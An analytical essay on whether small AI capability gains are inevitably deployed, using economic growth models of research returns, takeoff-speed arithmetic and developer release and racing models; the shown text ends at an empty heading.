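# Does every small gain in AI capability get deployed? Diminishing research returns, takeoff speed and voluntary slowdown

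## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to do tasks such as writing text and software. A new model can usually do somewhat more than the one before it. A marginal capability gain is the improvement over the best existing model that comes from one more round of research or spending.

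A common argument starts from these gains and ends with the claim that nobody can stop AI progress. It has four steps:

1. Research keeps yielding some gain in capability, however small.
2. Each gain is worth its cost to someone.
3. That party deploys it, that is, puts it to use.
4. So nobody can stop progress in AI.

The argument bears on two disputes. One is about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The other is about voluntary slowdown, meaning developers or states choosing to build or deploy AI more slowly than they could. If step 4 is right, calls for a lasting halt are futile. However, the argument's best-known proponents each defend only part of it, and they do not all defend the same part.

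### Who defends which step

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave a popular version of the claim in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He asked his audience to accept that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. If so, he thought the speed of research didn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone." His examples of what could halt the work were nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, and he did not include a decision to stop.

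This does not quite follow mathematically, because gains can stay positive forever and still add up to very little. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the example of a 10% increase in machine intelligence that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would be about 21%, even if the series never ended. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times the first gain. Harris therefore needs a premise about how fast the gains shrink. Chalmers suspects that they would not shrink at first, since a 10% improvement in design ability might well produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%.

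The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the first step more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". He argues that general advances in knowledge and instruments make even a neglected technology easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false if some capability is physically possible but too hard to reach even with unlimited time, or if people never develop a technology that they could have.

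The conjecture supports the four-step argument less than it first appears to. It gives no timetable, and it assumes that effort continues, so it cannot be evidence that effort will continue. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply "even that it will be used at all", so the conjecture does not support step 3.

Step 2 depends on cost, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed in a short February 2025 essay, "Three Observations". His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (copy on Bored Reading). If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor, say ten. His second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison 2025). His third is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence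 is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future (as given on AI for Less Suffering).

The argument depends mostly on that third observation. Suppose each step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. If each step also multiplies the value by ten, value keeps pace with cost. If it multiplies the value by only five, the next step will eventually cost more than it brings in, and a sensible investor will stop even though a further gain is still available. Altman forecasts that value will grow faster than cost, and he heads a company that depends on the investment.

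The most sweeping version of the claim comes from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate whole jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put up. Their main evidence is that inventors have repeatedly made the same invention independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

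They also have to explain why some technologies stalled. Nuclear power was easy to restrain, in their view, because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do much the same job for nearly the same price. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so a single generation of restraint proves little. They conclude that nobody can forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", but grant that people may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

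This test counts against the four-step argument, because the model people already have is a very good substitute for a slightly more capable one. By the standard that Barnett and colleagues apply to nuclear power, small gains should be among the easiest things to give up. Their case is about the large benefit of fully automating work, and a company that wants this benefit may take many small steps to get there. But it would then take each step because it wants full automation or fears that a rival will achieve it first, and those reasons can weaken if the company's expectations change.

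People who believe in step 4 also disagree about whether to welcome it. Harris is frightened, while Mechanize thinks "we should be glad". *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, warns that governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may not treat them well.

### Choosing not to proceed

Chalmers allows for the option that Harris left off his list. He argues that AI far beyond human intelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can arise from circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. They can also arise from motives, since people might be disinclined to build such systems or might prevent others from doing so by legal, financial or military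 means.

Chalmers thinks obstacles of this kind are more serious than diminishing returns, although he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. With his qualification, step 4 becomes something like "progress continues unless the people who could make it don't want to, or someone stops them". This claim is weaker but more useful, because it raises the question of what the people involved want.

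What they want depends partly on what they believe about each other. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea of an unstoppable AI transformation back to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993, Vinge added human competition to the forces behind it, arguing that there was so much to gain that people would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini call writers who treat the transformation as certain "strong transformationalists" and those who treat it as likely, such as Bostrom, "weak" ones.

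Fisher and Severini's main objection is that the strong belief is self-fulfilling. If artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They offer a history of ideas and do not measure how much the belief has influenced any company, but their logic is sound. A developer that deploys only because it expects others to deploy would behave differently if it expected restraint, so step 3 is partly a claim about expectations, which can change.

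The belief has reached legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. An executive of the chip company Nvidia testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, noted that some experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that the belief led legislators to dismiss an option before anyone had examined it. Her quotations make that plausible for Blumenthal, but they don't show how much the belief mattered compared with Congress's other reasons for not acting. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same theme in essays by Altman and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which present advanced AI as the natural next chapter of human history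 and obscure the decisions of particular companies.

### Diminishing returns as an argument against a fast takeoff

Step 1 is compatible with diminishing research returns, a pattern in which each further proportional improvement takes more research effort than the last. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* uses this pattern to argue against a different claim, that AI will speed up AI research so much that near-infinite improvement follows within weeks. The essay argues that every research field in history has run into diminishing returns, so the probability of such a runaway is "far less than 0.01%". This is consistent with step 1, because AI could always go on improving without such a runaway.

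The estimate is much too confident. Even if no field has ever exploded, we would need about 30,000 independent fields to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 10,000. AI may also not resemble the other fields. Particle accelerators sped up physics, but no accelerator ever did a physicist's whole job. From the New World responds that companies also use their resources to improve themselves, and they too eventually stop growing. That is a fair analogy, but companies rely on human staff to improve themselves, and they cannot copy those staff. The essay's further claim that AI tools struggle even with cosmetic changes to software is out of date.

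### Three curves

"Diminishing returns" can refer to at least three relationships, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between them.

One curve relates research effort to the number of better methods it produces. Growth models express it as an equation for research progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places the central difficulty of forecasting here, in the balance between what AI can add to research and the growing effort a field needs to keep up its pace. Another curve relates computing power to capability, and Altman's logarithm roughly describes it. The two can diverge because a laboratory can still improve its models by buying more chips when it has run out of ideas, or by finding better methods when it cannot get more chips.

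The remaining curve relates capability to usefulness, and it can be flat where the others are steep, or the reverse. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will succeed about 37% of the time on a 100-step job where any mistake ruins the result. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time, so a gain of less than one percentage point turns an unreliable tool into a fairly good one. But the same gain matters far less if the user can spot and fix mistakes along the way, and hardly anyone will notice it if the job has only one step.

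Step 1 requires at least one of the first two curves to keep rising. Step 2 also requires usefulness to rise fast enough to pay for the research and the chips. People can easily misjudge where a curve will flatten. Fisher and Severini recall that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

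### From training to adoption

The word "deploys" in step 3 also covers several different events. Suppose a developer sells a model that fills in expense claims from photographed receipts, and it gets 96 receipts in 100 right. The developer then trains a new version that gets 97 right. So far the new version exists only as a file on the developer's servers, and customers don't yet benefit from it.

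The developer's own accounts department then starts to use the new version. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. Next the developer offers the model to a few chosen customers, and later to everyone, which is external deployment. One customer is a building firm, whose clerk goes on checking every claim by hand because three receipts in 100 are still wrong and she cannot tell which. A year later the firm decides that she need check only the large claims, a change it could have made with the old version, and it begins to save some time. This is adoption. The adoption lag is the delay between a technology's availability and its productive use by most of those who could benefit.

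The building firm in this example might gladly pay for one more correct receipt in 100, but only the developer can decide to release the model, and developers have sometimes withheld finished models. The stages also affect takeoff speed differently. A model that reads receipts does nothing for AI research, but one that writes good research code can speed up the next round of work without being released. A slowdown that covered only external deployment would still allow this.

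Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to Mechanize, argues mainly that people can steer which technologies they develop first, but one of its examples concerns the difference between having a technology and using it. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations all arrived at. Drago replies that the Aztecs knew the wheel but put it on children's toys and carried their goods without it. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago thinks people could have pushed carts themselves, but even if the historians are right, the example still shows that a society can have an invention without putting it to practical use.

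Drago also complains that no evidence could ever contradict the claim that "it will spread in the end", and he is clearly right on this point. In the receipt reader example, "some firm will eventually use it" has the same problem. A testable version would be: "The developer will release it within a year, because one more correct receipt in 100 pays for the work."

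## Growth models: what diminishing returns do to the pace of research

Step 1 of the argument, like the claim that "it will spread in the end", can't be tested until its defenders say how large the gains are, how quickly they come and how much research they take. To explain why living standards keep rising, economists developed equations that relate these quantities. The equations describe only how research effort leads to better methods and don't cover whether anyone uses them.

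### Romer's constant growth

The usual starting point is Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*. Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize for this work, treated technology as a stock of designs. A design differs from a machine or a skilled worker because any number of people can use it at once. The same is true of a better way to train an AI model, since once somebody has found it, every later training run can use it without further research. In slightly simplified notation, Romer's equation is

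$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta N A$$

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, N is the amount of skilled labour in research, and δ (delta) is a constant for that labour's productivity. Because A also appears on the right-hand side, researchers achieve more as technology advances. Romer's example is that an engineer working today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of 100 years ago because she can draw on everything learned since.

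Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is δN. A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant percentage growth. If 100 researchers raise efficiency by 10% this year, the same 100 will raise it by 10% next year and every year after that.

Any version of step 1 would need little more than this result, but Romer admitted that he had built it into the model. His equation makes new designs exactly proportional to A, and he wrote that unbounded growth is therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose this equation partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out. He also wrote that if researchers' productivity did not keep up with A, skilled people would leave research for manufacturing, and growth would slow. So even in this optimistic model,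 people do research only as long as it pays.

### Jones's correction

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones pointed out that Romer's equation does not fit the data. As Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, productivity growth had been fairly stable over time, while the resources going into research had grown exponentially. If the growth rate were δN, ten times as many researchers should have brought growth that was ten times as fast. Jones changed the equation, which in the notation of his later papers becomes

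$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta N^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Lambda (λ) measures how much a proportional increase in simultaneous research effort speeds up progress. If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is 3/4, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

Beta (β) is how strongly past progress makes the next improvement harder. Its effect is easiest to see in the growth rate, which is now

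$$\frac{dA/dt}{A} = \frac{\delta N^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If beta is 0 and lambda is 1, this is Romer's model. If beta is 1, the growth rate that the same researchers achieve halves each time the technology doubles, and if beta is 2, it falls to a quarter. Any beta above zero means diminishing research returns, and researchers have measured a beta above zero in many industries.

When beta is between 0 and 1, such as 1/2, accumulated knowledge still helps researchers, who add more to the technology each year in absolute terms. But the technology grows proportionally faster than these yearly additions, so the percentage gain shrinks.

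In Jones's model, the growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the last fraction grow equally fast, which means the technology must grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is roughly how many times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1/2, for example, research effort must grow by 6% a year to keep the technology growing by about 3% a year.

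Constant percentage growth thus requires ever more research, and Jones (1998) concludes in *Growth* that exponential growth cannot continue without a growing population. Some rival models he reviews avoid this conclusion by letting the number of product lines grow with the population, but this works only if the two grow in exact proportion, which is about as special an assumption as Romer's.

Research effort can't grow quickly for long if it depends on people. A field that started with 10,000 researchers and tripled their number every year would need more people than there are on Earth within 13 years. Growth would have to slow well before then, unless machines took over the research.

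### Gains that never stop

Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never stop, but like those in Chalmers's example, they add up to a limited total, in this case 1. Some technologies follow this pattern because they have a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out core calculations on a chip. A kernel that is 50% efficient can never become more than twice as efficient. If each year's research removed half of the remaining waste, efficiency would rise to 75%, 87.5%, 93.75% and so on, with yearly gains of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the original waste. Research on this kernel would always yield some gain, but after five years less than 2% of the chip's capacity would be left to recover.

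Jones's equation has no ceiling. If the number of researchers stays constant and beta is above zero, the technology rises without limit at a falling rate. Writing A₀ for the starting level and g₀ for the starting growth rate, the solution is

$$A(t) = A_0\,(1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

and the growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + βg₀t).

A technology can also level off without any physical limit if research effort shrinks. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models this with a falling population, where there are always more ideas to find but eventually too few people to find them. Suppose living standards start out growing at 1% a year while the population falls by 1% a year. Even with Romer's assumption that ideas never get harder to find, living standards level off at about 2.7 times their initial level. With values of beta and lambda that fit the data, they reach only 1.6 to 1.9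 times their initial level.

### Freezing research effort

An example shows how much of a fast pace can come from growth in effort. Let lambda and beta both be 1, so r is also 1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance) and research effort both triple every year. Growth in effort alone would triple efficiency's growth rate each year, but growing difficulty alone would cut it to a third, so the rate stays the same. After five years, efficiency is 3^5 = 243 times its starting level.

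Now suppose developers freeze research effort at the start of those five years. Because beta is 1, the exponent on A in Jones's equation is zero, so the right-hand side depends only on δ and N. Both are now constant, so efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. That amount depends on the growth rate at the moment of the freeze. Tripling in a year corresponds to a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If efficiency starts at 1, it gains about 1.10 a year and goes to 2.1, 3.2, 4.3, 5.4 and finally 6.5.

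So efficiency grows about 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold on the old path. In the fifth year it grows by 20% instead of 200%. It would still reach 243 times its starting level, but after 220 years instead of five. A delay that long counts against Harris's view that the speed of research doesn't matter.

Calculating from cumulative effort gives the same answer. If effort had always tripled every year, all the research done before the freeze would equal 0.91 years of work at the frozen level. Five more years at that level bring the total to 5.91 years, 6.5 times as much. Since r is 1, efficiency rises by the same factor.

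The result depends heavily on beta. The table keeps lambda at 1 and starts every case with efficiency tripling each year.

| Beta | Yearly growth in effort that keeps efficiency tripling | Growth in efficiency over five years of frozen effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | None | 243-fold |
| 1/2 | 1.7-fold | 14-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 3.5-fold |

In Romer's model, freezing research effort would not slow progress, because the existing researchers would keep up the old pace. With a beta of 1 or 2, a freeze removes most of the progress without anyone having to stop work. Halving research effort every year, with a beta of 1, would keep the total gain below 2.6-fold forever.

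All of this assumes that research effort stays constant if people decide to hold it constant. That is reasonable for human researchers, but it can fail if AI does the research.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do, and the stock of chips is fixed. Suppose also that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that those chips can run. The effective research effort N is then proportional to A, and we can replace N in Jones's equation with kA, where k is a constant. Collecting the constants into a single number c gives

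$$\frac{dA/dt}{A} = \frac{\delta (kA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Better technology now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It provides more researchers, which raises growth by the power lambda, and it makes improvements harder to find, which lowers growth by the power beta. If lambda is greater than beta, which is the same as r being above 1, growth speeds up as the technology improves. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and lambda is 1:

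- With a beta of 1/2, r is 2. The next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and each one is about 30% shorter than the one before.
- With a beta of 1, r is 1. Every doubling takes 12 months, so growth is exponential.
- With a beta of 2, r is 1/2. The next doublings take 24, 48 and 96 months, and growth fades although the AI researchers keep multiplying.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) argues that growth accelerates if outputs more than double when cumulative inputs double. In its example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and the system reinvests a tenth of that output, so inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. If 400 units of input later produce 40 units of output, inputs still grow by 1%. But if they produce 80, the system reinvests 8 and inputs grow by 2%, so growth has sped up.

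If r stayed at 2, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, though this shouldn't be taken literally. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 as a system nears its physical limits, so any acceleration would be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Jones likewise sees no obvious reason for beta to stay constant, and compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins may alternate with poor ones and the diamonds eventually run out. We could therefore infer from an r above 1 today that progress is about to speed up, but very little about where it would end.

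The threshold of 1 also depends on research effort growing in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two factors: how much AI capabilities rise with efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capabilities. The loop accelerates only if r multiplied by both factors exceeds 1. If doubling efficiency raised effective research effort by only 41%, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale, r would have to exceed 2. Shortages of computing power for experiments, or of tasks that AI can take over, could weaken the loop in this way.

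### I. J. Good's "unquestionably"

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway progress. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback loop runs into a bottleneck.

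They are right, because Good's premise establishes that there is a feedback loop but not how strong it is. In the example where r is 1/2, AI researchers design better AI researchers without end, as Good supposed, yet each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. His conclusion needs the further premise that r is above 1, or the equivalent in a richer model. That is an empirical claim, which could become true later even if it is false now. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

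Good's critics can also overstate their case, because growth that slows over time can still start so fast that people living through it would probably call it an explosion. Forethought separates the initial speed-up, when AI takes over from people, from the question of whether progress accelerates afterwards. Suppose human researchers have been doubling efficiency every year, and automation then multiplies research effort by 100 overnight. If lambda is 1 and beta is 2, r is only 1/2. Efficiency would still grow about 70-fold in the first year, then double in the second and rise by half in the third.

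This example favors Good's argument because a lambda of 1 assumes that 100 times as many researchers never get in each other's way. If lambda were 1/2, the hundredfold increase in effort would speed up research only tenfold at first. Still, the example shows that a takeoff could be fast even with an r below 1, although it couldn't keep getting faster without more chips or people.

### Inputs that people can withhold

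In both Romer's equation and Jones's, progress is zero when N is zero. Step 1 therefore needs the same condition as Bostrom's conjecture, which is that research keeps yielding gains as long as somebody keeps supplying researchers and computing power. If beta is above zero, the percentage gains shrink unless that supply grows. People decide how much to supply, and the pace of recent progress is partly the result of their decisions to increase the budget rapidly.

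A self-sustaining acceleration would remove part of this control. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. Freezing the number of human researchers and chips, which was very effective in the worked example, would then not stop the acceleration. Something like step 4 follows from the growth equations only in this case, and even then only for a freeze.

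AI researchers would still need chips and electricity, and people could take some of these away. In the example with an r of 2, if a government halved the computing power available for AI research, the growth rate would immediately fall by half. It would then climb as efficiency improved, and return to its level before the cut once efficiency had doubled twice. A single cut would therefore cause a delay, and a lasting slowdown would require repeated cuts or a complete stop. With an r below 1, the growth rate would keep falling after the cut without further action.

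Humanity has already been through one long acceleration of this kind. Forethought describes how a larger population came up with more ideas for improving farming, and better farming could then feed a still larger population. The population doubled from about 200 million to 400 million in the first 1,100 years of the common era. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

That acceleration has ended. Better technology still makes it possible to feed more people, but women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. Jones gives rates of 1.8 in the United States, 1.6 in Germany and 1.3 in Italy. The loop needed people to keep having large families as they grew richer, and they chose to have smaller ones. Those choices took generations to slow population growth, whereas in the example with an r of 2, efficiency doubles twice more in the 15 months after the first doubling.

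## Decision models: when a developer releases a small improvement

The growth equations leave out the developer's decision to release a better model. A simple rule for this decision compares what the improvement adds with what the release costs:

$$\text{release if}\quad \text{added value} > \text{serving} + \text{testing} + \text{switching} + \text{expected harm}$$

Serving means running the model for customers, and switching means adapting to a new version. Expected harm is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would do.

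In the earlier receipt example, the developer's new version reads 97 receipts in 100 correctly, up from 96. Suppose its customers process a million receipts a month, each misread receipt costs them $2 to fix, and the developer can charge for everything they save. The new version then prevents 120,000 mistakes a year, worth $240,000. The table compares a version that needs an extra half a cent of computing per receipt with one that needs an extra two cents.

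| Over one year | Half a cent extra | Two cents extra |
|---|---|---|
| Added value | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Extra serving cost | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Testing | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Switching | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm (1% chance of a $2 million fault) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Net gain from release | $70,000 | −$110,000 |

The break-even point is an extra 1.1 cents per receipt. If Altman is right that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, the expensive version's extra cost would be below that a year later, though by then the developer may have something better. The developer could also sell the expensive version now, at a higher price, to customers for whom a mistake costs much more than $2.

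A developer may count only the harm it has to pay for. If the release also caused $100,000 of expected harm to outsiders with no legal claim, the cheap version would still earn the developer $70,000 but leave society as a whole $30,000 worse off.

Developers can also choose when to release and to whom. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a laboratory whose new AI can help both to repair software and to attack it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and write a working exploit. If both sides get the AI at the same time, attackers still have fewer steps to complete. In the model, the laboratory does best by giving defenders early access for long enough to balance their safety against the drawbacks of delaying the public release. However, Landolt and colleagues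 assume that the laboratory cares about the defenders' welfare, and they took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models.

### Costs that no longer count

The rule leaves out the cost of research because the developer has already spent that money when it decides about release. Suppose the cheap version of the receipt reader took $200,000 of research. A developer that knew in advance how small the gain would be wouldn't start the research, since the release brings in only $70,000. But once it has spent the $200,000, releasing the model reduces its loss from $200,000 to $130,000, so it releases the model.

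Diminishing research returns affect whether a developer starts work on an improvement. If an earlier gain of one receipt in 100 cost only $50,000 in research, it was worth pursuing, but the next gain of the same size will cost more and may not be.

Developers can still end up with improvements that weren't worth making, because they don't know in advance what a training run will yield. Suppose the $200,000 project had an even chance of gaining one receipt in 100 or three. Three would bring in $550,000 after the same costs, so the average outcome is $310,000 and the project looks worthwhile. If the developer gains only one, it still releases the improvement, even though it wouldn't have paid for the project had it known the result.

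A company may even release upgrades that reduce its own profits. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) models a software monopolist whose new version can open old files, while the old version can't open new ones. If the new version costs nothing to develop or produce, the monopolist never withholds it, because new customers prefer it. Existing users must then learn the new version or be unable to open new files. If 80% of users have the old version and learning the new one costs each of them $50, getting everyone to upgrade costs an average of $40 per user. An upgrade worth $30 per user then costs more than it's worth, but the monopolist sells it anyway. Its first customers may foresee this and pay less for the original, so the company could be better off committing in advance not to upgrade.

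The claim that the monopolist never withholds an upgrade depends on production being free, which is roughly true of a word processor. Each use of an AI model requires chips and electricity, so the claim applies only to AI improvements that cost little or nothing extra to serve.

### Waiting for the next version

Testing and switching are one-off costs, so a release has to last long enough to repay them. In the cheap case, the new receipt reader earns about $13,300 a month after serving costs and expected harm, so it takes almost seven months to recover the $90,000 spent on testing and switching. If the developer expects a better version in three months, it should skip this one. Faster progress can therefore make a developer less willing to release a small improvement.

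Users face the same choice. Suppose a new version comes out every month, each worth $100 a month more to a firm than the last, and switching costs the firm $1,200. The firm does best by switching every fifth month. It then pays an average of $240 a month for switching and forgoes an average of $200 a month in improvements, a total of $440, compared with $1,200 if it switched every month. It therefore skips four of every five versions, though it would adopt them all if switching were free.

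If each version added only $50 a month, the firm would switch every seventh month. Small gains can thus accumulate until they are worth adopting, but this doesn't always happen. A firm that looks two years ahead won't spend $1,200 on an improvement worth less than $50 a month. If each gain is smaller than the last, all future gains together may add up to less than that, in which case the firm won't switch again.

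The firm in this example follows a threshold rule, which Balcer and Lippman derived in 1984. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) describes the rule as saying that a consumer should buy when the best available version is ahead of the one she owns by more than a certain amount. Balcer and Lippman also claimed that faster progress raises the threshold, and the firm in the example does wait for a larger total improvement when progress is fast ($500 a month) than when it is slow ($350). However, *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations* (Kornish, 1999) points out an error in their proof of this claim.

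Smith and Ulu show that the chance to upgrade later can be a reason not to buy now. In their example, a consumer has three periods left and owns a product worth 1 to her per period. The current version is worth 2.8 per period and costs 3, while the next two versions are free and worth 2 and 3 per period. If she can buy only once, she should buy now, for a net benefit of 5.4, compared with 5 if she waits. If she can buy repeatedly, she should wait and take both free versions, for a net benefit of 6, compared with 5.6 if she buys now. AI customers who expect next year's models to be cheaper and better are in a similar position.

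### What rivals change

Competition can change the value of an improvement to its developer. Suppose the only supplier of receipt readers earns $1 million a year, and a slightly better model would raise this to $1.1 million. The supplier gains only $100,000 because the new model mostly replaces sales of the old one. A newcomer with no old sales to lose might gain $300,000 from the same model. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow used this "replacement effect" to argue that a monopolist sheltered from competition has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm (Gilbert, 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*).

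Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached a different conclusion in 1982, in a model where the newcomer can also compete for the patent. If the supplier would earn $1.1 million with the patent but only $500,000 if the newcomer entered, the patent is worth $600,000 to the supplier. The newcomer would pay at most $300,000, so the supplier outbids it. The patent is worth more to the supplier because competition would lower the two firms' combined profit from $1.1 million to $800,000.

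This pre-emption argument makes the strong assumptions that the highest spender is nearly certain to win and that the patent blocks every other way into the market. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) shows that the argument also assumes that firms can't sell patents to each other afterwards. If they can, a newcomer who is better at research always wins. Jennifer Reinganum found that if research is uncertain and the invention is large enough to free the winner from competition with the old product, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. But Gilbert reports that when an invention is only slightly better than what exists, a monopolist can still invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

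Even if pre-emption works, it only gives a monopolist a reason to own an improvement, because the patent keeps the newcomer out whether or not the monopolist uses the improvement. Pre-emption is therefore better support for the claim that someone will pay for small gains than for the claim that someone will deploy them.

AI developers are in a different position, because several have similar models and patents rarely stop one from training a model as good as another's. Gilbert cites a result by John Vickers that in an industry with several similar firms, a newcomer values a small enough cost reduction more than an incumbent does. The replacement effect also weakens when a rival is about to release a similar improvement, because the developer will lose some of its old sales even if it holds back.

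How many sales a developer would lose to a rival's improved model depends on how many customers would switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a business may have to adapt its application when it changes models, even if the two models get similar benchmark scores. Few customers will do that for a model that reads one more receipt in 100 correctly. A rival's small improvement therefore threatens a developer's sales less than a large one would, and gives it less reason to release an improvement of its own.

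### Racing to the precipice

The models so far concern profit, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how competition affects safety when teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

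Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

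or full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
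| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak may take risks to compensate, and a leader may take risks if it knows a rival is close behind. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity between them reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

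Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The model gives limited support to the claim that small gains always get deployed. It assumes that every team builds its AI, with no option of staying out, and that the first to finish takes the whole prize. A slightly better receipt reader would not win its developer such a prize. In terms of the release rule, the model explains why competitors may spend too little on testing, though they need not, since the two teams in the first row take every precaution.

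Competition can have this effect with ordinary prizes too. *Racing to Release* (2026), a study of openly shared AI models, draws on an economic model in which promising projects attract more competitors, who finish them sooner and at lower quality.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which two companies each choose safe or unsafe development every round. An unsafe company advances 1.5 steps instead of 1. It earns 2.4 instead of 1.0 if its rival is safe, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival is unsafe. Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. Its only drawback is a risk to the company, which builds up over the race, so a company has reason to choose safe development only if it takes this risk seriously.

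### The unilateralist's curse

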